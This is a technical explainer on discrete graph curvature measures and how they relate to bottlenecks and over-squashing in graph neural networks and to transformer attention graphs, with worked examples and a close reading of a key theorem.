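# Discrete Graph Curvature as a Diagnostic for Attention Patterns and Information Bottlenecks

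## What are attention graphs, bottlenecks and curvature?

Discrete graph curvature is a family of measures that assign each edge of a graph a number based on what surrounds its two ends. The number is high where many other short routes link the two neighbourhoods, and low, often negative, where the edge is nearly the only link between them. The idea comes from Riemannian geometry, in which Ricci curvature describes how a surface or a space bends. Researchers who work on graph neural networks (neural networks that take a graph as input) use graph curvature to find places where a network loses information passing between distant parts of a graph.

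Since 2024 a few groups have applied the same measures to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. For each piece of a text, a transformer calculates how much to draw on every other piece, and these amounts form a table that can be read as a weighted graph. In *On the Ricci Curvature of Attention Maps and Transformers Training and Robustness*, Farzam et al. (2024) presented their work as the first study of the geometry of these graphs. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between curvature and false answers. In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) looked for a link between curvature and mistaken steps in mathematical solutions.

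### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a graph of a molecule, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the edges may represent interactions between them. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of its neighbours. The adjacency matrix represents the graph as a square table with a row and a column for each node. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. If the edges have weights, the entry is the edge's weight instead of 1. If the edges have directions, the entry in row *i* and column *j* can differ from the entry in row *j* and column *i*.

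A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each node and revises it layer by layer. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, breaks a layer into three steps. The network first constructs a message along each edge from the representations at its two ends. It then combines the messages that arrive at a node, by an operation such as a sum, a mean or a maximum, for which their order makes no difference. Last, it updates the node's representation from the old one and the combined message. In symbols,

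$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N_i} \psi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of node *i* at layer $\ell$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, $\psi$ constructs the messages, $\bigoplus$ combines them and $\phi$ makes the update. Training sets the details of $\psi$ and $\phi$. The procedure as a whole is message passing. One layer carries information across one edge, so anything that starts five edges away needs five layers to arrive, and every node in between has to relay it along with everything else it receives.

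### From an attention matrix to a graph

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a representation of its own. In every layer an attention mechanism then mixes these representations. The model derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key is a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights:

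$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

(Most models also divide the score by a constant first.) Token *i* receives the average of the value vectors under these weights. The weights for the whole text form the attention matrix. Each row belongs to one attending token and sums to one. Column sums can vary, so a token may receive attention from the entire text or from almost none of it.

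Models that write text one token at a time add a restriction, the causal mask: a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph*, describes the mechanism. The model adds minus infinity to the scores of all later tokens, and softmax then gives them a weight of exactly zero. For the text "The cat sat down" a masked attention matrix might look like this (the numbers are invented):

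| Attending token | The | cat | sat | down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| down | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first token can attend only to itself. It also receives the most total attention, 2.3 compared with 0.2 for the last token, partly because every token can attend to it.

A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values and therefore its own attention matrix. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Jalilifard and colleagues examined, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single text produces 1,024 matrices. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to each token's existing representation through what is called the residual connection. A small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately, so in a standard transformer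 information moves between tokens only through attention.

An attention matrix can be read as the adjacency matrix of a graph whose nodes are the tokens. Each non-zero entry is a directed edge with the attention as its weight. Joshi shows that the attention update has the same form as message passing on a complete graph, where every node is a neighbour of every other. The message from token *j* to token *i* is *j*'s value vector times $a_{ij}$, and the update sums these messages. A transformer computes a new attention graph for each text, in each layer and each head, whereas a molecule's graph is given as input.

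Kim and colleagues draw an edge from the attending token to the token it attends to, so under the causal mask edges always point backwards in the text. Information travels in the opposite direction, from the earlier token to the later one.

Papers also differ in how they build the graph. Kim and colleagues average the weights over all heads in a layer and remove the edges from tokens to themselves, which gives one graph per layer. In the example above, that leaves six edges, and the outgoing weights of "down" sum to 0.8. Jalilifard and colleagues calculate a separate result for each head. Averaging is simpler but can hide a specialised head. If one head in 32 puts all of a token's attention on one earlier token and the other 31 put none there, the averaged edge has a weight of about 0.03.

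Neither construction has an edge for the residual connection. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) include it in a graph with a node for each token at each layer. They add the identity matrix to the attention matrix and rescale, so that half of each row's weight goes to the token's own previous representation. The row for "down" changes from 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.6. The even split is a simplification, since it doesn't depend on how large the vectors are, but it shows how much a graph of raw attention can leave out.

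Attention graphs, whose nodes are tokens, also have uses that don't involve curvature. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network directly on them in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. Researchers who study "circuits" inside language models use a different kind of graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes these graphs as having nodes that are usually attention heads and MLPs, and edges that represent what one component passes to another.

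### Bottlenecks, over-squashing and over-smoothing

A bottleneck is a part of a graph where much information must pass through few or weak edges. Lee illustrates it with a barbell graph, which has two dense clusters of nodes joined by only a few edges, called bridges. All information passing between the clusters must cross a bridge.

*On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) introduced the term over-squashing for the damage this does. The amount of information flowing towards a node can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has four neighbours, then after five layers as many as 484 other nodes may have contributed to a single representation, whose length has stayed the same. Distant inputs then have hardly any influence on it. Researchers usually measure this influence with the Jacobian, a derivative that shows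 how much the output changes when the distant input changes slightly.

The same thing might happen at a single token in a text. Jalilifard and colleagues sketch a sequence in which the fourth token gathers the context of the first three. The fifth token attends mostly to itself, which keeps much of that context from going further.

Over-smoothing differs from over-squashing: the representations of all nodes grow more alike as layers are added. Lee compares this to dollops of paint that swirl together under a brush until they become one colour. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) says that over-smoothing depends mainly on the depth of the network and over-squashing mainly on the shape of the graph, so a network can have one problem without the other.

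Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, object that many papers treat over-squashing as a synonym for a bottleneck in the graph. A bottleneck is a feature of the graph, while over-squashing is a loss of influence in a network that runs on it, and whether a bottleneck causes over-squashing has to be shown case by case. They also dispute that over-smoothing is inevitable. In their experiments on Cora, a standard dataset, the differences between neighbouring nodes grew with depth in one type of network. In several others the differences shrank, but doubling the weight matrices reversed this trend.

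### Curvature in three pictures

Two travellers who set out side by side in the same direction and keep going straight will converge on a sphere, stay parallel on a plane and drift apart on a saddle-shaped surface. Ricci curvature is positive on the sphere, zero on the plane and negative on the saddle. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) extend this idea to graphs in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* by following one further edge from each of two neighbouring nodes.

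Two travellers start at opposite ends of an edge, and each takes one step to another node. In a complete graph, they can step to the same third node, which closes a triangle. The curvature is positive, and the two starting nodes would remain closely connected even without the edge between them. In a grid, they can take parallel steps to adjacent corners, which closes a square, and the curvature is zero. In a tree, where the curvature is negative, the branches never meet again. After one step each, the travellers are three edges apart, and the only path between them crosses the edge they started from.

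Topping and colleagues proposed a measure, balanced Forman curvature, that reproduces all three pictures. Each edge of a complete graph with *n* nodes has curvature *n*/(*n* − 1), which is slightly above 1 when *n* is large. Each edge of a grid has curvature 0. In a tree, the value is −2/3 if every node has three neighbours and −1.6 if every node has ten, close to the measure's lower limit of −2. The bridge of a barbell resembles a tree edge because nothing else connects the neighbourhoods at its two ends, so an edge with very negative curvature is a natural candidate for a bottleneck.

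Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every token gives some attention to every token the mask allows. If one ignores weights and directions, the attention graph of any text is therefore a complete graph, with the same positive curvature on every edge and no bottleneck. Any information that curvature gives about a particular text must come from the weights and directions, or from discarding the weakest edges. The sign of the curvature is also harder to interpret in attention graphs. In the weighted formula that Kim and colleagues use, it depends partly on how many edges adjoin the edge being measured, and they warn that a negative value alone does not establish a bottleneck or an error.

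### Other meanings of "curvature"

Curvature of the attention graph is a property of an edge between two tokens, and it depends on the attention on that edge and on the edges around it. Research on language models also uses the word "curvature" for several other things. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) measures how sharply the path of representations turns from one token to the next within a layer. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) follows a single token through the layers and measures the turns in its path. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) also concerns paths through the layers. In *HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025), curvature is a property of the space that contains the token embeddings, and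 the language models are built in a negatively curved space. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) calculates edge curvature on a graph that links each word to the words with the most similar embeddings. Random points also give positive values on such a graph, so a positive result means little without a comparison. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studies loss curvature, which describes how a model's error changes with its parameters. *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers* (Khan) is the closest to curvature of the attention graph, because it treats attention heads as transition probabilities on a space with distances between tokens.

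### The open questions

It is not obvious that curvature is still useful for attention graphs. Topping and colleagues worked with undirected, mostly unweighted graphs, on which a missing edge is an obstacle. An attention graph is directed, has almost no missing edges, and usually omits the residual connection, so an edge with very negative curvature may not mark a place where information is scarce on the other side. It also matters what the few existing studies have found, and whether simpler statistics of the same attention weights would have done as well. To help people oversee a deployed model, curvature would have to reliably detect when an instruction early in a long text has stopped influencing the output, or when information reaches the output by an unexpected route.

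## How is the curvature of an edge calculated?

Several formulas assign each edge a number based on the analogy with a sphere, plane or saddle, and they can give the same edge very different values. A graph of six nodes shows this. Nodes A, B and C form one triangle, nodes X, Y and Z form another, and a single edge links C to X. C and X have degree 3, and the other four nodes have degree 2. Edge C–X is the bridge of this small barbell graph, while edge A–B is a side of a triangle and doesn't touch the bridge. The formulas below are for undirected, unweighted graphs. The directed, weighted version for attention adapts one of them.

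### Ollivier–Ricci curvature

Yann Ollivier set out his definition in *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces* (2009). It starts from a random walk. A walker at node *i* steps to one of the node's neighbours, all equally likely, so the walker's next position has a distribution $\mu_i$ with mass $1/d_i$ on each neighbour, where $d_i$ is the degree of *i*. A walker at node *j* has a distribution $\mu_j$ of the same kind. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(\mu_i, \mu_j)$ is the least total cost of moving one distribution onto the other, where the cost of each move is the mass times the number of edges it crosses. Hehl (2024), in *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature of Regular Graphs*, compares this to reshaping one pile of earth into another. The curvature is

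$$\kappa(i,j) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{d(i,j)},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two nodes, which is 1 if they are neighbours. The curvature is positive if the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the nodes themselves, and negative if they are farther apart.

For the joining edge, C's distribution has a third of its mass on each of A, B and X, and X's distribution has a third on each of C, Y and Z. A cheapest plan for moving the one onto the other is:

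| Mass | From | To | Edges crossed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | A | C | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | X | Y | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | B | Z | 3 | 1 |

The total is 5/3, so the curvature is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3. Most of that total comes from the mass that has to travel from B to Z across the whole bridge.

To check that no plan is cheaper, give each node a height: 3 for A and B, 2 for C, 1 for X, and 0 for Y and Z. Neighbours never differ by more than 1, so mass that crosses one edge can descend by at most 1. The average height of C's distribution is 7/3 and that of X's is 2/3. Any plan must therefore cost at least the difference, 5/3. (The general principle is Kantorovich duality: the best such lower bound always equals the cost of the cheapest plan.)

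For the edge A–B, A's distribution has half its mass on B and half on C, and B's has half on A and half on C. The half on C stays in place, and the other half moves one edge, from B to A. The average distance moved is 1/2, so the curvature is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

In both cases each portion of mass could move as a whole. Hehl shows that this is always possible when the two distributions consist of the same number of equal portions. It isn't possible for the edge A–C, whose ends have different degrees. A's distribution consists of two halves and C's of three thirds, so a half has to be split. Wiesler (2025) explains in *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature of Riemannian Manifolds and Directed Graphs* that Gaspard Monge's original transport problem did not allow splitting, but Leonid Kantorovich's later version does. The curvature of A–C is 1/3.

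### Idleness and the Lin–Lu–Yau limit

Ollivier noticed that a walker who always moves can give a misleading curvature. His example is a cube in *N* dimensions, whose corners are strings of *N* zeros and ones, and each step changes one digit. Two walkers who start at neighbouring corners are always an odd number of steps apart, so they never meet, and the curvature of the edge is 0. The cube resembles a sphere in other respects, so one would expect a positive value. Ollivier let the walker stay put with probability 1/2, which gives every edge a curvature of 1/*N*.

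The idleness, *p*, is the probability of staying put. The distribution has mass *p* on the node itself and $(1-p)/d_i$ on each neighbour. For A–B the curvature is 1/2 without idleness. It rises to 1 at *p* = 1/3, where both distributions have a third of their mass on each corner of the triangle and no mass needs to move. It then falls to 3/4 at *p* = 1/2 and to 0 at *p* = 1, as it does for every edge, because all the mass stays on the two endpoints, which are one edge apart.

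In 2011 Yong Lin, Linyuan Lu and Shing-Tung Yau removed the need to choose an idleness. They divided the curvature by 1 − *p* and took the limit as *p* approaches 1:

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{LLY}}(i,j) = \lim_{p \to 1} \frac{\kappa_p(i,j)}{1-p}.$$

In practice nobody has to take a limit. Bourne, Cushing and colleagues (2017), in *Ollivier-Ricci idleness functions of graphs*, proved that the curvature is a straight line in *p* from 1/(*D* + 1) up to 1, where *D* is the larger of the two degrees. Any idleness in that range therefore gives the limit after division by 1 − *p*. For A–B, the value at *p* = 1/2 gives 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/2. For the joining edge, the value at *p* = 1/2 is −1/3, which gives −2/3, the same as without idleness. (*Idleness Functions for Ollivier-Ricci Curvature on Hypergraphs* (2026) has a similar result for hypergraphs, whose edges can contain more than two nodes. There the line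 is straight from *p* = 1/2.)

So the choice of convention triples the curvature of one edge and leaves that of another unchanged. Bourne and colleagues proved that the Lin–Lu–Yau limit is never below the value without idleness and exceeds it by at most 2/*D*. On A–B the difference is 1, the most their bound allows. On an edge with an endpoint of degree 100 it is at most 0.02, so the choice matters mainly where degrees are low. The choice can also change the sign, as in graphs Hehl constructed with edges whose curvature is negative without idleness and positive in the limit.

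### Forman curvature and its augmented version

Robin Forman's definition, from 2003, has a different origin. He worked with cell complexes, which are shapes assembled from points, edges, faces and higher-dimensional pieces, and adapted a classical formula that relates curvature to the Laplace operator. Sreejith and colleagues brought the definition to networks in *Forman curvature for complex networks* (2016). A follow-up, *Systematic evaluation of a new combinatorial curvature for complex networks* (2016), points out that it works with any positive weights on nodes and edges. If all the weights are 1, the formula reduces to

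$$F(i,j) = 4 - d_i - d_j.$$

The formula is equivalent to starting at 2 and subtracting 1 for every other edge that touches *i* or *j*. It uses 4 instead of 2 because the two degrees count the edge itself twice. The joining edge touches four others, so its curvature is −2, while A–B touches two, so its curvature is 0.

Every additional edge at either endpoint lowers plain Forman curvature, so it tends to be negative where degrees are high, even if the additional edges make the neighbourhood better connected. *Comparative analysis of two discretizations of Ricci curvature for complex networks* (Samal, Sreejith and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a complete graph, where Ollivier–Ricci curvature is close to its maximum and Forman curvature is as low as it can be for that number of nodes. In a complete graph with ten nodes, every edge has an Ollivier–Ricci curvature of 8/9 without idleness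 and a Forman curvature of −14.

Forman curvature computed only from node degrees can miss a bottleneck. Suppose two complete graphs of ten nodes each are connected through one extra node, which has a single edge to each graph. Those two edges carry all traffic between the graphs, and their Forman curvature is 4 − 10 − 2 = −8. Most edges inside the complete graphs have a curvature of −14, so a search for the most negative edge would lead to the best-connected part of the graph.

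The augmented version corrects for triangles. Samal and colleagues treat each triangle as a filled-in face, which changes Forman's general formula in two ways. The two other edges of the triangle no longer count against the edge, which restores 2, and the face itself adds 1. With *t* triangles on the edge,

$$F^{\#}(i,j) = 4 - d_i - d_j + 3t.$$

The curvature of A–B is now 3 instead of 0, and the joining edge stays at −2 because it is in no triangle. In the example with the extra node, edges inside the complete graphs rise from −14 to about 10, while the two connecting edges stay at −8 and become the lowest.

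Augmented Forman curvature still does not count squares, so every edge of a square grid has curvature −4, although a grid is the standard example of a flat graph. *The Effectiveness of Curvature-Based Rewiring and the Role of Hyperparameters in GNNs* (Tori, Holst and Ginis, 2024) describes a further variant that adds 2 for every four-cycle containing the edge. Each grid edge is in two four-cycles, so its curvature under this variant is 0.

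### Balanced Forman curvature

Topping and colleagues designed balanced Forman curvature in 2021 to combine a formula that one can calculate by counting with the behaviour of Ollivier's definition. For an edge whose endpoints both have degree 2 or more,

$$\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) = \frac{2}{d_i} + \frac{2}{d_j} - 2 + \frac{2t}{\max(d_i,d_j)} + \frac{t}{\min(d_i,d_j)} + \frac{s_i + s_j}{\gamma \, \max(d_i,d_j)}.$$

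If either endpoint has degree 1, the curvature is 0 by definition.

The first three terms alone give the curvature of an edge in a tree. The next two terms increase the curvature for the *t* triangles that contain the edge, with *t* taken relative to the larger endpoint degree in one term and the smaller in the other.

The last term is for four-cycles. $s_i$ is the number of neighbours of *i* that form a four-cycle with the edge, with no diagonal inside, and $s_j$ is the same for *j*. The largest number of these four-cycles that pass through a common node is $\gamma$, and dividing by it avoids counting them twice. For example, if two neighbours of *i* both link to the same neighbour of *j*, then $s_i$ is 2, $s_j$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 2, so the sum counts as 1.5 instead of 3. In terms of moving earth, the shared node has room for the mass of only one of the two neighbours, and the other's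 has to go farther. If there are no four-cycles, the last term is 0.

The formula is easier to read when both ends have the same degree *d* and no four-cycles overlap. If *q* is the number of neighbours on each side that are in no triangle and no such four-cycle with the edge, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) = \frac{2 + t - 2q}{d}.$$

Triangles raise the numerator, squares do not change it and loose neighbours lower it, which matches the pictures of the complete graph, grid and tree. If there are no four-cycles, the numerator equals the augmented Forman curvature. Dividing by the degree keeps the result from growing with the size of the neighbourhood. For the joining edge, *t* = 0, *q* = 2 and *d* = 3, which gives −2/3. For A–B, *t* = 1, *q* = 0 and *d* = 2, which gives 3/2.

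Topping and colleagues proved that balanced Forman curvature is never greater than Ollivier–Ricci curvature, a bound that holds only for the Lin–Lu–Yau limit. Without idleness, A–B has an Ollivier–Ricci curvature of 1/2 and a balanced Forman curvature of 3/2. The two can differ even in the limit because the balanced formula does not include longer cycles. In a ring of five nodes, each edge has a balanced Forman curvature of 0 and a Lin–Lu–Yau curvature of 1/2.

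Jürgen Jost and Shiping Liu also published a lower bound for the version without idleness in 2014. It can be computed from just the degrees and the number of triangles, and it happens to equal the exact value on every edge of the six-node graph. Tori and colleagues include it in their comparison as a separate curvature.

### One graph, six sets of numbers

The graph has three kinds of edge: the bridge, the two triangle edges away from it, and the four triangle edges that touch it.

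| Measure | C–X (bridge) | A–B (away from the bridge) | A–C (touching the bridge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollivier–Ricci, no idleness | −2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ollivier–Ricci, idleness 1/2 | −1/3 | 3/4 | 5/12 |
| Ollivier–Ricci, Lin–Lu–Yau limit | −2/3 | 3/2 | 5/6 |
| Balanced Forman | −2/3 | 3/2 | 5/6 |
| Forman | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Augmented Forman | −2 | 3 | 2 |

All six measures rank the edges in the same order, with the bridge lowest, but their values are on different scales and can't be compared across rows. A value of −2 is unremarkable for plain Forman curvature, which has no lower limit, whereas balanced Forman curvature can only approach −2, and the theorem linking it to over-squashing concerns edges close to that limit. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore can't be reused for another. Readers also can't reproduce a paper's Ollivier–Ricci curvature values unless the paper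 states the idleness parameter.

The software used can also change the calculated curvature. Tori and colleagues found that the code Topping and colleagues originally released for balanced Forman curvature miscounted four-cycles, and they tested the faulty version as a separate measure.

### What the measures cost

Plain Forman curvature takes two subtractions per edge once the degrees are known. According to Topping and colleagues, the computation for Ollivier–Ricci curvature scales with the number of edges times the cube of the maximum degree, because each edge requires solving a transport problem, while balanced Forman curvature scales with the number of edges times the square of the maximum degree. The difference grows with density. In a complete graph of 1,000 nodes, which has about 500,000 edges, these products are about 5 × 10¹⁴ for Ollivier–Ricci curvature and 5 × 10¹¹ for balanced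 Forman curvature.

In practice, the slowest version of Forman curvature varies from graph to graph. *Rewiring Networks for Graph Neural Network Training Using Discrete Geometry* (Bober, Monod and colleagues, 2022) reports running times for a program that repeatedly finds the most negative edge of a graph and adds a new edge near it. On a graph with 4,388 nodes and 21,907 edges, the program took about 7 minutes with plain Forman curvature, 15 with augmented Forman and 85 with balanced Forman. On a larger and denser graph, with 245,778 edges, it took about 175 minutes with the augmented version and 107 with the balanced one. On two other graphs, the balanced version ran out of memory. Each combination of graph and curvature was timed only once, so small differences mean little, but plain Forman was faster than balanced Forman on all ten graphs where both finished.

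### Do the measures agree on real networks?

If a cheap measure ranks edges in nearly the same order as an expensive one, there is little reason to pay for the latter. Samal and colleagues tested this on 17 real networks, from road maps to friendships between dolphins. They calculated the rank correlation between Ollivier–Ricci curvature (with idleness) and each of the two Forman versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.43 for plain Forman curvature and 0.71 for the augmented version. Behind the medians is a wide spread:

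| Network | Plain Forman and Ollivier–Ricci | Augmented Forman and Ollivier–Ricci |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago roads | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Jazz musicians who worked together | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Dolphins often seen together | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Zebras seen interacting | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| Internet (autonomous systems) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Hamsterster, a social network | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Triangles account for much of the improvement. The road network has almost no triangles, so the correction changes nothing. In the jazz network, two musicians who have played together often share other partners, which creates many triangles, and the correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the last two networks, the augmented version is still a poor substitute.

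Samal and colleagues also compared the curvature measures with edge betweenness, which is high for edges that lie on many shortest paths and is commonly used to find bottlenecks. Ollivier–Ricci curvature correlated negatively with betweenness on all 17 networks, from −0.17 to −0.94, so edges with low curvature tended to lie on many shortest paths. Augmented Forman curvature had a similar range of correlations, from −0.27 to −0.80. Plain Forman curvature had a weaker correlation, which was slightly positive on three networks.

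In random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the correlation between augmented Forman and Ollivier–Ricci curvature fell from 0.90 to 0.04 as the average degree rose from about 3 to about 10. The jazz network is even denser, with an average degree of 28, but still has a correlation of 0.90, so density probably lowers the correlation mainly where triangles are rare. Attention graphs also have many triangles, but Samal and colleagues tested only undirected, unweighted graphs, so we can't tell from their correlations which measure is better for attention.

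## Why should negative curvature mean lost information?

The reason to read very negative curvature as a sign of lost information comes from research on graph neural networks that began with an experiment by Alon and Yahav. They gave networks a task whose answer depends on many distant nodes at once. The graph is a binary tree with all its edges pointing towards the root. Every leaf has a letter and a number, the root has only a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. The pairing of letters with numbers differs from graph to graph, so all the pairs have to travel up to the root.

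With the leaves four steps from the root, a graph convolutional network (one of the simplest standard types) reached 70% accuracy. At five steps, none of the four types Alon and Yahav tested reached 100%. These accuracies are on examples the networks had trained on tens of thousands of times, so the networks could not fit even their training data. A type that weights incoming messages by attention still reached 100% at four steps. Alon and Yahav attribute this to attention letting the root ignore one of its two branches, so that a single vector has to hold the contents of only half the leaves.

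### A bound on influence

Topping and colleagues turned this observation into mathematics by bounding the Jacobian. In the networks they consider, each node sums its neighbours' messages with weights from the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$. To construct this matrix, one adds an edge from every node to itself and divides the entry for nodes *i* and *j* by $\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be upper limits on the slopes of the update function and the message function. Write $J_m(i,s)$ for the size of the Jacobian of node *i*'s representation after *m* layers with respect to the input at node *s*. If the two nodes are exactly *r* + 1 edges apart, then

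$$J_{r+1}(i,s) \le (\alpha\beta)^{r+1}\,(\hat{A}^{r+1})_{is}.$$

The matrix entry is a sum over the shortest paths between the two nodes, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The entry is therefore small if there are few such paths or if they pass through nodes with many neighbours.

For a binary tree, Topping and colleagues give the entry as $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3^{-r}$. This is the chance that a random walker who starts at the root heads straight for one particular node: 1/2 at the root, then 1/3 at each of the *r* nodes in between. It is 1/162 for a node five steps away and about 1/39,000 for one ten steps away. (With the self-loops in $\hat{A}$, each node in between contributes 1/4 instead of 1/3, so the decay is even faster.)

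The bound is only an upper limit, so actual influence may be far below it. Large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can cancel the decay, because $(\alpha\beta)^{r+1}$ also changes exponentially with distance.

### The theorem about very negative edges

Topping and colleagues' Theorem 4 connects this bound to balanced Forman curvature. Take an edge between *i* and *j*, with $d_i \le d_j$, and a network of at least two layers whose slopes never exceed $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose that some positive number $\delta$ meets three conditions:

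- $\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) \le -2 + \delta$, so the curvature is within $\delta$ of its lower limit;
- $\delta < 1/\sqrt{\max(d_i,d_j)}$;
- $\delta < 1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest number of four-cycles on the edge that share a node.

Then there is a set $Q_j$ of more than $1/\delta$ nodes, all two steps from *i*, for which

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{k \in Q_j}\, J_2(k,i) < (\alpha\beta)^2\,\delta^{1/4}.$$

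On average, *i* has little influence over a sizeable group of nodes just beyond *j*. The same upper limit on this influence holds between any layer and the one two layers later.

The set $Q_j$ consists of *j*'s loose neighbours, which form no triangle or four-cycle with the edge. Curvature near −2 requires both degrees to be high and triangles and four-cycles to be rare in comparison, which leaves *j* with more than $1/\delta$ loose neighbours. The Jacobian bound limits *i*'s influence on each loose neighbour to the total weight of the two-step paths from *i* to that neighbour. One of these paths goes through *j*, and the weights of such paths add up to at most 1 over $Q_j$, so they average less than $\delta$. Any other two-step path goes through a common neighbour of *i* and *j*. A common neighbour with few edges reaches only a few nodes of $Q_j$, while one with many edges gives each of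 them little weight. Balancing these two cases gives the exponent 1/4.

### A test on two cliques

Two cliques (complete graphs) of *n* nodes each, joined by a single edge, or bridge, make a good test because the bridge is clearly a bottleneck and the exact influence is easy to calculate. Both ends of the bridge have degree *n*, and the bridge is not part of any triangle or four-cycle, so its curvature is 4/*n* − 2 and the smallest possible $\delta$ is 4/*n*. The degree condition becomes $4/n < 1/\sqrt{n}$, which holds only for *n* above 16.

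At *n* = 17, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the theorem limits the average influence across the bridge to about 0.70. The value from the matrix is much smaller, about 0.003. It is the product of the weights 1/18 and $1/\sqrt{18 \cdot 17}$ along the only two-step path from *i* to a node *k* in the other clique, which goes through *j*.

| Nodes per clique | Curvature of the bridge | Ceiling from Theorem 4 | Two-step influence across the bridge | Two-step influence within the clique |
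| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1.60 | none | 0.0087 | 0.094 |
| 17 | −1.76 | 0.70 | 0.0032 | 0.057 |
| 100 | −1.96 | 0.45 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | −1.996 | 0.25 | 0.0000010 | 0.0010 |

The last two columns are matrix entries, which equal the influence exactly in a network that only takes these weighted sums. With ten nodes per clique, *i* influences the other nodes in its own clique about 11 times as much as those across the bridge, but the theorem doesn't apply. Where it does apply, its upper bound is about 220 times too high at 17 nodes per clique and about 250,000 times too high at 1,000.

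Because the curvature of an edge is never below $2/d_i + 2/d_j - 2$, the degree condition requires both ends to have at least 17 neighbours, which rules out every bond in an ordinary molecule. But Tori and colleagues noticed that the proof uses this condition only to ensure that $\delta$ is at most 1 divided by the number of triangles on the edge. A bridge has no triangles, so under this weaker condition the theorem also covers the ten-node cliques, with a ceiling of 0.80.

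The ceiling is loose partly because it allows for triangles. Without triangles, the proof gives a ceiling of $\delta$ instead of $\delta^{1/4}$. At *n* = 17, $\delta$ is 0.24, which is still about 74 times too high. When triangles are allowed, the proof gives $3\delta^{1/4}$, and Topping and colleagues absorb the 3 into the constants. No entry of $\hat{A}^2$ can exceed 1, so if the 3 is kept, the ceiling is informative only when $\delta$ is below 1/81, which corresponds to a curvature below about −1.988.

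The theorem therefore supports only a narrow inference when used as the basis for a detector. If an edge meets the conditions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not large, influence across it over two steps is weak. We can't infer how weak from the size of the upper bound, and an edge that fails the conditions may be just as much of a bottleneck. Influence can also fade without negative curvature. In a ring of more than four nodes, every edge has a balanced Forman curvature of 0, but each node passes its information on in two directions, and influence shrinks exponentially with distance.

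### The Cheeger constant and the spectral gap

The curvature of an edge depends only on the edge's surroundings. The usual measure of a bottleneck in the whole graph is the Cheeger constant $h$. For any split of the nodes into two groups, one can divide the number of edges between the groups by the smaller of the two groups' degree sums, and $h$ is the lowest value that any split gives. In the six-node barbell graph, the best split separates the two triangles. It cuts one edge and leaves degrees of 2 + 2 + 3 on each side, so $h$ = 1/7. For two cliques of *n* nodes joined by one edge, $h$ is 1/(*n*(*n* − 1) + 1), or 1/273 at *n* = 17.

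Trying every division is impractical for large graphs, so researchers calculate the spectral gap $\lambda_1$ instead, the first non-zero eigenvalue of the normalised graph Laplacian. The Cheeger inequality ties the two together:

$$2h \ge \lambda_1 \ge \frac{h^2}{2}.$$

For the six-node graph, the inequality places the spectral gap between 0.01 and 0.29, and the actual value is about 0.20. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes the spectral gap as a proposed key indicator of over-squashing.

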